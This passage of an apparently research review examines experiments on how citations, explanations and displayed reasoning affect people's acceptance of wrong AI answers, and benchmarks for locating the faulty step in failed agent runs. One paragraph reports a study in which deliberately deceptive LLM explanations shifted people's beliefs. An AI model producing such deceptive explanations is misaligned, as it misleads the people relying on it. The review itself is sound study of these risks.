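|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised people's agreement with both correct and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation raised agreement with correct answers by 6 percentage points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. The difference between these two effects was statistically significant, but Kim and colleagues do not report the 6-point rise as significant by itself. When the response also had an explanation, adding sources raised agreement with correct answers by only 2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by only 6.

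Sources reduced overreliance, but participants who had them still accepted about seven in ten wrong answers. The rate was high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible than the right ones.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were internally inconsistent. In one, Brazil was said to have more than two thirds of South America's population, but the populations given, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put its share at about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that had inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those that had consistent ones. The inconsistencies arose naturally and appeared in only three questions, so other features of those questions could explain part of the difference.

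The best design also depends on how often the system is right. Theta was right half the time, and at that rate participants did best with sources alone (52.6% correct, against 51.5% with sources and an explanation). If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, they would get 69% correct with sources alone and 74% with both. The two designs would do equally well with a system that was right about 57% of the time. A product team with an accurate system could therefore reasonably keep the explanations, even though users would accept more of the system's errors.

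### What happened when people opened the links

Participants opened at least one link in 25.8% of the cases where Theta gave sources. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened any, while 45 did so every time. When Theta was wrong, their own answers were correct at these rates:

| Participants' use of sources | Correct answers when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|
| Theta gave no sources | 19.5% |
| Theta gave sources, participant opened none | 24.2% |
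| Theta gave sources, participant opened at least one | 37.0% |

People who opened links did better, but this may be because those who chose to open them were more careful or already suspicious of the answer. Still, 63% of those who opened a source accepted the wrong answer. They may have skimmed the page or opened one that didn't settle the question.

Participants could check answers against good sources, which Kim and colleagues found were all real and relevant and tended to be accurate, even when the answer was wrong. An audit would count an accurate source cited for a wrong answer as not supporting it, but the mismatch could warn a reader about the error. In the exit questionnaire, 45 participants wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with a source. Checking would help less if the cited page repeated the error or did not exist, which audits of deployed systems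 sometimes show.

### Experiments that measured trust

When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised participants' average rating of how well it justified the answer from 2.81 to 3.90 on a seven-point scale, but participants agreed with the answer less often. Someone who saw only the ratings might have concluded that sources make people more likely to believe errors.

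In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask ChatGPT any ten questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had zero, one or five citations. The study also recorded whether participants checked the citations. The software found the cited pages with a web search after ChatGPT had written the answer. For some participants, it replaced these pages with random ones from other people's questions.

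Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. The evidence is weak for the abstract's claim that citations increased trust even when they were random. In the regression, citations added 0.39 points and making them random subtracted 0.27, leaving a gain of 0.13. Judging by the group sizes and the spread of the ratings, the standard error of that gain is at least 0.1, so it could easily be due to chance. Ding and colleagues report a direct comparison only for random citations that participants had checked. Those answers scored 7.55, not significantly different from answers without citations.

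The 0.27-point penalty for random citations is also puzzling. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the mouse over that number, which they did for 9.8% of answers. Until then, a random citation looked the same as a valid one. If only the checked answers caused the penalty, they would have had to score nearly three points lower, and they did not. Trust also did not fall significantly after someone checked a random citation. The penalty may therefore partly reflect differences between the people in the groups, especially since the analysis treated each person's ten ratings as independent.

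In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment, with 4,927 adults in the United States. They showed participants Google's AI-generated answers to nine queries, on subjects such as vaccines and gun control, with or without their reference links. Links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, a statistically significant but small effect.

They also prepared a second version of seven of the nine answers, with one link that was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust was almost the same in both versions, and Li and Aral conclude that links create trust even when they are invalid. But the other links in each altered answer still worked, so the result shows that people overlook one bad link among several, but not how they would react if every link were bad.

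One of the other two answers gives more direct evidence of misplaced trust. The query was about government policy to fight inflation, but the answer from Google's system included higher spending and lower taxes, which are measures against deflation, and cited an article on fighting deflation. Adding the links significantly increased trust in this answer, although the cited article's title could have alerted readers to the error. This was only one query, and the participants' rating of the answer's accuracy was one of five ratings that Li and Aral averaged into the trust score.

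### Preferences between two answers

*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied people who asked their own questions on a public website. Two anonymous search models answered side by side, and the user could vote for the better response. The researchers collected more than 12,000 votes between March and May 2025 and fitted a model that predicts each vote from the differences between the two answers.

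Users preferred answers with more citations. Between two otherwise equal answers, a one-unit advantage in citations on the study's normalized scale would raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 55% (coefficient 0.209). Length had a larger coefficient of 0.334.

For about 800 conversations, an LLM judge also checked whether each cited page supported its claim. The coefficient was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect. This suggests that users rewarded citations without checking them, though Miroyan and colleagues stress that the analysis is correlational. Answers with more irrelevant citations may also cover more of the topic or differ in other ways that users like. Users can vote for an answer without believing it, and only about a fifth of the questions were simple factual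 lookups.

These preferences still give a company that trains or selects its models on user votes a reason to add citations, but little reason to make sure the citations support the claims.

### How often people open sources

People check sources at very different rates depending on the setting:

| Setting | What counted as checking | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, think-aloud study | Checking sources that ChatGPT provided | 64% of cases |
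| Kim and colleagues, online experiment | Opening at least one of three links | 25.8% of cases |
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation to see its address | 9.8% of answers |
| Google users in March 2025 | Following a link in an AI summary | 1% of visits |

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzed a month of browsing records from 900 adults in the United States. About 18% of their searches produced an AI summary. Users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to results pages with a summary and 15% of visits to results pages without one.

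The 1% is the only rate in the table from ordinary use, but it is approximate. Pew Research Center repeated the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, and the results may have differed from what users saw in March. It also recorded no more than three links per summary. Summaries appeared more often for questions and long searches, so the drop from 15% to 8% may be partly due to the kind of search. Many people who ask Google a simple question have little reason to check the answer, so the 1% doesn't show how often people check an answer they intend to act on.

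The experiments probably overstate everyday checking. Participants knew that researchers were studying them, and in the think-aloud study a researcher was watching over video.

### When citations could help or harm

The results are compatible if citations reduce overreliance among people who open them and increase it among people who don't. In an invented example, people accept 70% of a system's wrong answers when there are no citations. With citations, those who don't check accept 75% and those who check accept 40%:

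```
wrong answers accepted = 75% × (1 − share who check) + 40% × share who check

26% of people check:   65.9%
14% of people check:   70.1%
 1% of people check:   74.7%
```

With these numbers, citations reduce overreliance if more than about one in seven people check them, and increase it if fewer do. The same design could reduce overreliance in an experiment like Kim and colleagues' but increase it if people checked at the rate observed on Google.

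Kim and colleagues' data support only half of this explanation. Participants who opened links accepted fewer wrong answers, but those who ignored the links did not accept more than participants without sources (75.8% against 80.5%). The slightly lower rate may be due to chance or to differences between people who click links and people who don't. The evidence that unopened citations make people accept errors comes from ratings and votes, but the experiment with Theta shows that ratings can rise while acceptance falls.

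The time it takes to check a citation should affect both how many people check and what they find. In that experiment, participants spent an average of 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they didn't. At one extra minute per citation, a report with a hundred citations would take more than an hour and a half to check. An interface that displays the exact sentence from the source could cut that minute to a few seconds, if the sentence contains enough context to reveal an error.

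A randomized experiment could test the explanation by showing people the same correct and wrong answers in four versions: without citations, with citations they can see but not open, with ordinary links, and with the relevant passage displayed beside each claim. Researchers would record whether people accept each answer. If people accept more wrong answers with citations they can't open than with no citations, the appearance of citations alone causes overreliance. If they accept fewer wrong answers with displayed passages than with links, making citations easier to check reduces overreliance. Random assignment would also avoid comparing people who choose to click with people who don't.

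Such an experiment would need about 1,250 independent judgments of wrong answers per version to detect a rise from 70% to 75% in how often people accept wrong answers. With a realistic system that is right 90% of the time, researchers would have to show about 12,500 answers per version to collect that many judgments.

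## Experiments on how people use displayed reasoning

A reader who doubts a citation can open the source. Displayed reasoning usually comes with no source to check, so the reader has to find any mistake in the text itself. The faithfulness of the reasoning matters less for finding mistakes, because people can spot or overlook a wrong multiplication whether or not the chain of thought is faithful.

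Kim and colleagues found that a paragraph of explanation made people agree more often with both correct and wrong answers. Those paragraphs were ordinary explanations, not a model's chain of thought. In 2026, several teams tested chains of thought too, in full and as summaries.

### Solving problems with a chatbot

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people in the United States ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. One problem quotes Voltaire's remark that common sense is not so common and asks which of five statements most nearly parallels it. Participants had to send at least one message per problem to an AI in a chat window beside it, and could send as many more as they liked before answering.

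One group saw only the AI's answers, and another saw a short summary of the reasoning with each answer. A third group saw the full reasoning first and could then press a button to see the answer or continue without it. The AI was right on five of the ten problems.

| Average result | Answer only | Summary | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimate of problems solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
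| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| How interesting it was to use (-3 to +3) | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| Length of session | 43 minutes | 59 minutes | 51 minutes |

People who saw the full reasoning solved 0.72 fewer problems than people who saw only answers, a medium-sized effect (0.54 standard deviations). Fernandes and colleagues had predicted that displaying reasoning would raise scores. Summaries did not change scores significantly, but they raised trust by about 0.3 standard deviations and interest by about 0.45. Full reasoning raised both by similar amounts. Ratings of usability and workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

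The comparison between summaries and answers alone is the more reliable one, because both groups used GPT-5. Judging by the spread of the scores, the true effect of seeing a summary was probably between 0.4 fewer and 0.2 more problems solved. That range rules out a sizeable benefit on these problems. The two groups also resemble users of hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic, who see a summary at most.

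GPT-5 provides only summaries of its reasoning, so Fernandes and colleagues gave the group with full reasoning a different model, the small open-weight gpt-oss-20b. They selected problems on which the two models scored equally, but this matched only the models' answers to the original problems. Participants could also ask follow-up questions, and GPT-5 may have explained the problems better or corrected itself more readily.

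The button was another difference. Fernandes and colleagues argue that it should have helped, because it let participants form their own view before they saw the AI's answer. If so, the harm from full reasoning was greater than the difference in scores. But the button may also have lowered scores, because anyone who continued without pressing it had to work out the model's answer from a long text or do without it. The loss of 0.72 problems could come from the length of the reasoning, the model, the hidden answer or some combination of these. A cleaner test would use one model, show participants either its full reasoning or a summary of that reasoning, and reveal the answer to everyone in the same way.

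### How well people judged their own performance

All three groups thought they had solved about eight problems. The group with full reasoning overestimated its score by 2.44 problems, against 1.74 for the answer-only group, a statistically significant difference. These two groups' estimates were almost identical (7.91 and 7.92), so the wider gap came entirely from the full-reasoning group's lower scores, although Fernandes and colleagues write that displayed reasoning inflated people's confidence in their own performance.

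The researchers promised participants a small bonus for an exactly correct estimate, to encourage them to estimate carefully. Participants also rated their confidence after each problem. They were more confident in one of their correct answers than in one of their incorrect answers only 56% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This rate did not differ significantly between groups, so displayed reasoning did not help people tell which of their answers were right.

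Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people mistake a pleasant, fluent interaction for a sign of their own success. Participants who found the chatbot more interesting overestimated their scores more, even after the researchers allowed for trust. But this is a correlation between ratings from the same session, and people may enjoy the system more because they believe they have done well.

In written comments, about 35% of the participants who saw the full reasoning described the AI as their main source of answers, and 21% said they formed their own view before comparing it with the AI's. Among participants who saw summaries, 28% described the AI as their main source and 29% formed their own view first, though differences of this size could be due to chance. Some participants found the full reasoning too long, and one asked the model to "dumb it down".

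Participants also answered a questionnaire on how carefully they plan, monitor and evaluate their thinking when they work with AI. Those who reported more care tended to overestimate their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.18). A company that asks users whether they check the displayed reasoning may therefore learn little about how well they check it.

### Accepting answers that are hard to check

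Scores on the LSAT problems combine the participants' own ability with their use of the AI. In *Evaluating the False Trust engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people the narrower task of judging whether the AI answer shown with an exam problem was correct.

The problems came from JEE Advanced, a difficult entrance exam for engineering colleges in India. The participants were high school graduates, who should have known enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow a solution but not enough to solve most of the problems themselves. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

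The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only the answers, another saw R1's full reasoning, and another saw a summary written by GPT-4o-mini. The other two groups saw explanations that a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote after R1 had answered. One of these groups saw arguments that the answer was correct, and the other saw arguments for and against it.

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong:

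```
false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

answer only:     52 / 110 = 47.3%
full reasoning:  54 / 129 = 41.9%
```

The answer-only group had the worst score of the five. But false trust can fall simply because people accept more correct answers, even if they accept just as many wrong ones, so looking at correct and wrong answers separately is more informative. The acceptance rate for wrong answers can be calculated from the published percentages. With full reasoning, people accepted 64.5% of all answers, and 41.9% of those were wrong, so accepted wrong answers made up 27% of the total. Since half of all answers were wrong, people accepted 54% of the wrong ones.

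| Display | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

When shown full reasoning, people accepted 15 percentage points more of the correct answers than when shown answers alone, and the same share of the wrong ones. With summaries, they accepted slightly more correct answers and slightly fewer wrong ones. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both, and the increase for wrong answers was only 4 points. The abstract calls reasoning and after-the-fact explanations "persuasive but not informative" because they increase acceptance whether or not the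 answer is correct, but the data do not support this for full reasoning.

Palod and colleagues also write that reasoning significantly increased false trust compared with showing no explanation, but false trust was lower with every kind of explanation. They acknowledge in a footnote that the answer-only group had the highest false trust, and attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge. But participants in the other groups had equally limited knowledge, so this cannot explain why their false trust was lower.

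The results don't prove that full reasoning is safe either. Each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so full reasoning could plausibly lower or raise the acceptance of wrong answers by up to 14 points. The gain on correct answers could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 2 to 28 points. Both ranges should be somewhat wider, because each person made several judgments.

Each person saw eight problems. Four were the same for everyone, so that differences in difficulty would not distort the comparison, and the other four were drawn at random for each person. The published rates combine both sets, so some groups may have had easier errors to find than others.

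### When people find the reasoning helpful

After each judgment, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. The share who said yes was highest for the one-sided argument and lowest for R1's full reasoning. Yet DeepSeek V3 had written the one-sided argument from only the problem and the answer, without seeing R1's reasoning, so it could not describe how R1 had reached that answer. Palod and colleagues also cite a study by Sharma and colleagues, in which people rated unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as genuine ones when they saw the two separately.

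The published percentages are detailed enough to calculate how often people accepted wrong answers depending on this rating:

| Display | Rated helpful | Wrong answers accepted if rated helpful | Wrong answers accepted if rated unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 56.5% | 84% | 22% |
| Summary | 64.0% | 71% | 18% |
| Argument for the answer | 83.0% | 60% | 50% |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 45% | 50% |

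When shown the full reasoning, people accepted 43 of the 51 wrong answers whose reasoning they rated helpful, but only 11 of the other 49. They rated the reasoning helpful for 62% of correct answers and 51% of wrong ones, so the rating was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Participants rated the reasoning after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer. Even so, a product team that chose its display by these ratings would have picked the one-sided argument, and people accepted the most wrong answers with that display.

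### Arguments for and against an answer

People who saw arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers overall. Finding the explanation helpful did not make them more likely to accept a wrong answer.

To produce this display, the researchers gave DeepSeek V3 the problem and R1's answer and asked for up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect. In one example, R1 had solved an integral correctly. The argument for its answer goes through the calculation, while the argument against it lists possible mistakes, such as treating an even function as odd, but doesn't show that R1 made any of them. Such a list gives readers errors to look for, but it can also make them doubt a correct answer.

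The comparison with the one-sided argument is the fairest test of adding counterarguments, because the same model wrote both versions. Acceptance of wrong answers was 11 percentage points lower with the two-sided version, but acceptance of correct answers was also 6 points lower. In a regression by Palod and colleagues, the reduction in accepting wrong answers is statistically significant (p = 0.017). In another regression, the two-sided group made more correct judgments than the answer-only group (p = 0.032). However, their simpler comparisons of the same rates are consistent with no difference in either case. This is odd, because allowing for several answers from each person normally makes a result less certain. The benefit is plausible, but confirming it would require a larger experiment. To detect a drop from 54% to 47% in accepting wrong answers, researchers would need about 800 independent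 judgments of wrong answers per group, eight times as many as Palod and colleagues had.

People who saw the full reasoning made as many correct judgments as people who saw the two-sided explanation. The full-reasoning group accepted more correct answers, while the two-sided group rejected more wrong ones. According to the abstract, however, only the two-sided explanation genuinely helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. Which display is better depends on how often the system is right and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

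If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, the two-sided display would prevent less than one acceptance of a wrong answer per 100 answers compared with full reasoning, and would make people reject between six and seven more correct ones. That could be worthwhile when a doctor is checking a drug dose, but not when somebody is looking for a recipe. These numbers are only a rough guide, because people would probably learn to trust the more accurate system and reject fewer of its answers.

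A developer who wants to know why the model made a mistake would still need the original reasoning and the execution trace, because a two-sided explanation does not record how the model reached its answer.

### Finding a planted mistake

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether people could find the mistake itself. They had GPT-5 solve 27 problems in arithmetic, logic and factual question answering in six formats:

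- a direct answer
- plain step-by-step reasoning
- several separate attempts, of which the reader sees one from the majority with the level of agreement
- a plan followed by its execution
- a series of smaller problems
- a general template applied to the case

The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in all six formats. They then planted one mistake in some of the solutions, either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Each of the 50 participants, recruited through announcements in university classes, looked for mistakes in six solutions to one problem.

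| Format | Chosen as favourite | Mistakes located | False alarms on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| Smaller problems | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |
| Several attempts | 0% | 73.2% | 12.5% |
| Direct answer | 6% | 60.0% | 12.5% |
| Plan, then execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Template | 14% | 52.2% | 17.4% |

More people preferred the plan than any other format, but they located only 57% of the mistakes in it (about 12 of 21), against 95% in plain steps (about 21 of 22). Even with so few judgments, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. This comparison is also fairer than some of the others because both formats had planted mistakes only in the arithmetic and logic problems, while the smaller-problems and template formats also had them in the factual questions.

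Lim and colleagues emphasize that people preferred formats that did not help them most. This is true of the plan, which 13 people chose as their favourite, but 11 chose plain steps. People located the most mistakes with plain steps and smaller problems. They also voted plain steps the format that made mistakes easiest to notice, and smaller problems the one that made them easiest to locate. So they were fairly good at judging which formats helped them find errors.

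The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. Lim and colleagues stress that the false alarm rate was 2.7 times as high with smaller problems as with plain steps (20.8% versus 7.7%). These rates most likely represent 5 of 24 solutions and 2 of 26, and a difference of three judgments is too small to show that the format makes people see mistakes that are not there.

The more structured formats made the organisation of the text more visible. About 60% of participants noticed a change of approach in the planned and template formats, compared with 45% in the several-attempts format. But participants agreed only weakly about which step led most directly to the answer. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), the template format scored 0.11, plain steps 0.30 and several attempts 0.37. A heading that marks the end of the plan may help readers navigate the text, but it doesn't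 show them which line to check.

The formats also differed in length, wording and detail, because GPT-5 received a different prompt for each. Lim and colleagues accept that these differences could explain some of the results. Researchers could isolate the effect of layout by taking one chain of thought that contains a mistake and changing only how it is laid out.

### From exam problems to everyday questions

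The participants who looked for planted mistakes did much better than those who judged the JEE answers, probably because they could check the steps. They could redo a sum in a school arithmetic problem, but a high school graduate may have to take most of a page of university-level calculus on trust. Palod et al. and Lim et al. both cite Fok and Weld, who argue that explanations help only when people can use them to verify the answer. The results fit this argument, though the experiments also differed in their participants, models and tasks.

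Summaries are harder to justify on these grounds. In the LSAT experiment, they raised trust and interest but not scores, and their effects on judgments of the JEE answers were small enough to be due to chance. Readers can't check a step that a summary leaves out, and although the raw text includes it, they may have trouble finding it there. Plain steps worked well in the experiment with planted mistakes, but the solutions there averaged about four steps, and a current model's chain of thought is usually far longer.

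A planted mistake may also be easier to find than a natural one, because the rest of the solution was originally correct and can contradict it. When a model misreads a problem at the start, every later step may be consistent with the misreading, so readers would have to check the chain of thought against the original problem to find the mistake.

Frequent errors probably made participants more alert. Half of the AI's answers were wrong in each of the LSAT and JEE experiments, and participants in the planted-mistake task knew to look for errors. Someone who uses a mostly accurate assistant all day has less reason to read its reasoning closely, so the experiments may overstate how many errors people catch in ordinary use.

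Exam problems also have a single correct answer and little connection to what people already believe. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, a preregistered online experiment on misinformation, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more often than honest ones. That is a worse result than any in the exam experiments, but these explanations were deceptive, whereas R1 and GPT-5 produced their reasoning in attempts to solve the problems. The result is therefore better evidence about the use of models to mislead people than about the effect of ordinary mistakes.

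Many workplace questions are easier to check than an exam problem if the reader sees the relevant step. The employee who asked about her leave can dispute the line "fractions round up" without advanced mathematics, as long as she sees it and can look up the firm's current rule. In the experiment with planted mistakes, participants with factual questions had source passages to check the reasoning against. But Lim and colleagues did not test the same solutions without the passages, so the results can't show how much being able to look up the rule would help her.

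## Benchmarks on finding the cause of a failure in an execution trace

When an agent fails, its developers can search the execution trace for the cause. If they find the component responsible, such as a planner or a search agent, they know which instructions and tools to examine. If they also find the step, they can go straight to the call that went wrong.

To test failure attribution, researchers collect failed runs, have people label the component and step responsible for each failure, and ask a program, usually an LLM judge, to find them. Component accuracy is the share of runs in which the program identifies the right component, and step accuracy is the share in which it identifies the exact step.

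The labels depend on what counts as the cause. In this invented run, a user asks when a bridge opened, and the system answers 1923 instead of 1932:

| Step | Component | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks the searcher for the year the bridge opened |
| 2 | Searcher | Opens an archive page that gives 1932, but reports 1923 |
| 3 | Writer | Drafts "The bridge opened in 1923" |
| 4 | Checker | Receives the draft and the page, with instructions to compare them, and approves the draft |
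| 5 | Writer | Sends the answer |

The searcher made the first mistake, but the checker was supposed to catch such mistakes, so the run could still have succeeded until step 4.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls an error decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several decisive errors, the paper chooses the earliest, which here is step 2. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, taking into account what each component is supposed to do. Here that is step 4. Failure wasn't literally inevitable at that point, because the writer might have happened to reread the page at step 5, so annotators have to judge which component was responsible for catching the error.

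A developer would probably want to fix both the searcher and the checker. But a judge that names step 2 would be right under only one of the two definitions.

### Who&When and TRAIL

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer questions using the web and other tools. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, and engineers designed the other, Magentic-One, by hand. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, or almost half an hour per failure. They sometimes had to revisit the websites an agent had used to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Even so, they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

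An LLM judge looked for the error in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time until it found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing which half of the log contained the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the responsible component and 14.2% for identifying the step. On Magentic-One's runs, no method found more than 8.8% of the decisive steps.

Scores have risen since then. In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a range of methods on the 126 failures from generated systems. The best method found the decisive step in 45.2% of them and the worst in 4.8%, while random guessing found it in 11.9%. The 45.2% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 14.2%, because Zhao and colleagues left out Magentic-One's runs, on which the 2025 methods did badly. In a separate evaluation, *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports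 50.0% step accuracy and 72.3% component accuracy for a method that first narrows the log to candidate steps. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) still describes finding the step as notably challenging, even for AgenTracer, a model trained specifically for the task.

The other early benchmark, *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), requires finding every error in a run, whether or not it was decisive. It contains 148 execution traces of agents that searched the web or repaired software, recorded in a format based on OpenTelemetry. Annotators marked 841 errors, an average of almost six per trace, including failed API calls and badly configured tools as well as faulty reasoning. In one case, an agent said it would call a search agent, but its code only printed the request on the screen.

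The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on a joint measure of identifying both an error's type and its location. This result is for models from early 2025 and is not comparable with step accuracy on Who&When because the tasks differ. Deshpande and colleagues also gave the software agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, to provoke mistakes, so the mix of errors may differ from what developers see in ordinary use.

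### Removing inputs from the log

The logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote, but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably find the cause of at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from such logs. In the bridge example, a log of outputs would show that the checker approved the draft, but not whether the checker had received the archive page. If it had not, the fault would be in whatever prepared its input.

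They built TraceElephant, released in April 2026, to include this information. It contains 220 failures from 380 runs of three systems:

- Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task (85 failures)
- Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team (91 failures)
- SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software (44 failures)

A program between each system and its model saved every request and response. For each step, the log contains the full input, the output and any tool call with its arguments, result and status. It also contains metadata on the whole run, including the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code.

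Three annotators with experience of debugging such systems labelled the failures and settled disagreements by discussion. Before the discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

In the main experiment, an LLM judge based on GPT-4o could browse the log and look up individual steps. The researchers repeated the test with parts of the log removed:

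| What the judge could see | Component accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No metadata | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| No metadata or inputs | 0.54 | 0.17 |

Chen and colleagues report that full logs improve accuracy by up to 76%, which is a relative gain. Step accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.30, or 13 percentage points, so the judge found the decisive step in about 67 of the 220 failures instead of 37. The paper also calls the 76% an "accuracy drop", but a fall from 0.30 to 0.17 is a drop of 43%.

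The paper concludes that missing information affects step accuracy more than component accuracy, which rose by only 22% in relative terms. In percentage points, however, the two gains were nearly the same (13 and 12). Full logs improved both, but the judge still missed the decisive step in about 70% of failures.

These results are for a judge that knew the correct answer to the task or, for software repairs, whether the tests had passed. Without this information, step accuracy was 26.1% and component accuracy was 59.1%. Developers often have a reference answer when they test a system before release, but may not have one when a user complains.

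### Replaying runs and changing the judge

An execution trace shows only what happened, so Chen and colleagues also let the judge test possible causes of the failure. The judge named up to three suspect steps and described what each should have produced. The software then reran the task up to a suspect step, changed that step's input to help the component avoid the mistake, and monitored the next three steps.

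Replay raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means the correct step was identified in about seven more of the 220 failures. Component accuracy hardly changed (65.9% to 66.7%). The paper reports the gain in step accuracy as 10%, which is again a relative increase.

The small gain may partly reflect the design of the test. The judge specified what the corrected step should produce, so if it misinterpreted the task, the replay could confirm a wrong diagnosis. The replay also stopped after three steps, so it could not show whether the correction would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues chose this limit because many failures came from flaws in the system's design, which one correction might not overcome, and because longer replays vary more by chance. Replay is harder outside a test environment, where web pages change and an agent may already have sent emails or altered records.

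Chen and colleagues also compared different models as the judge. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 did relatively well, while Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B did worse. They suggest that the last two are too small to follow a long chain of causes. But the models also differ in training, and the developers of GPT-4o and Claude have not published their models' sizes, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

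### Showing different parts of the same run

Natural failures differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which parts of a log a judge needs. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) generated artificial runs with a known fault and showed a judge several versions of the same run.

Each run had to update a record, such as a customer's ticket. In 216 of the 312 runs, the researchers made one component choose a valid reference to the wrong record. Several steps later, another component looked up the reference, and a tool updated the wrong record without reporting an error. Only a final check revealed the problem. The judge had to find the step where the first component chose the reference.

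With the full log, step accuracy ranged from 33.8% for Qwen 3.7 Max to 97.2% for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhu and Pu then kept only the fields that correspond directly to OpenTelemetry's general conventions, such as the tool's name, the status and the links between steps. The five models still detected nearly every failure, with almost no false alarms, but none located the faulty step in more than 0.5% of cases. In 99% of cases they instead picked the later update of the wrong record.

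Developers who leave content logging off, as OpenTelemetry does by default, are in a similar position. They may know that a run failed and where the problem appeared, but not where it began. Developers who opt in to recording content, or add their own fields, would have more information than this version of the log provides.

Zhu and Pu also removed one kind of information at a time on 144 of the failures. These are the step accuracies for two of the removals:

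| Judge | Full log | Without the list linking references to records | Without the chosen reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 31.2% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.3% | 66.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.1% | 30.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88.9% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 40.3% | 20.9% | 0% |

The scores of zero are partly a result of the design. The runs came in pairs that differed only in which component made the faulty choice. Hiding that choice made the two logs identical, so no judge could expect to get more than half of the runs right. The models got none right because they nearly always picked the later step that looked up the reference.

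Four of the five models did as well or better with a log that left out tool inputs and changes of state than with the full log. Qwen 3.7 Max improved from 40.3% to at least 81.2%. The extra details in the full log probably drew its attention to later steps, where the wrong record was easier to see.

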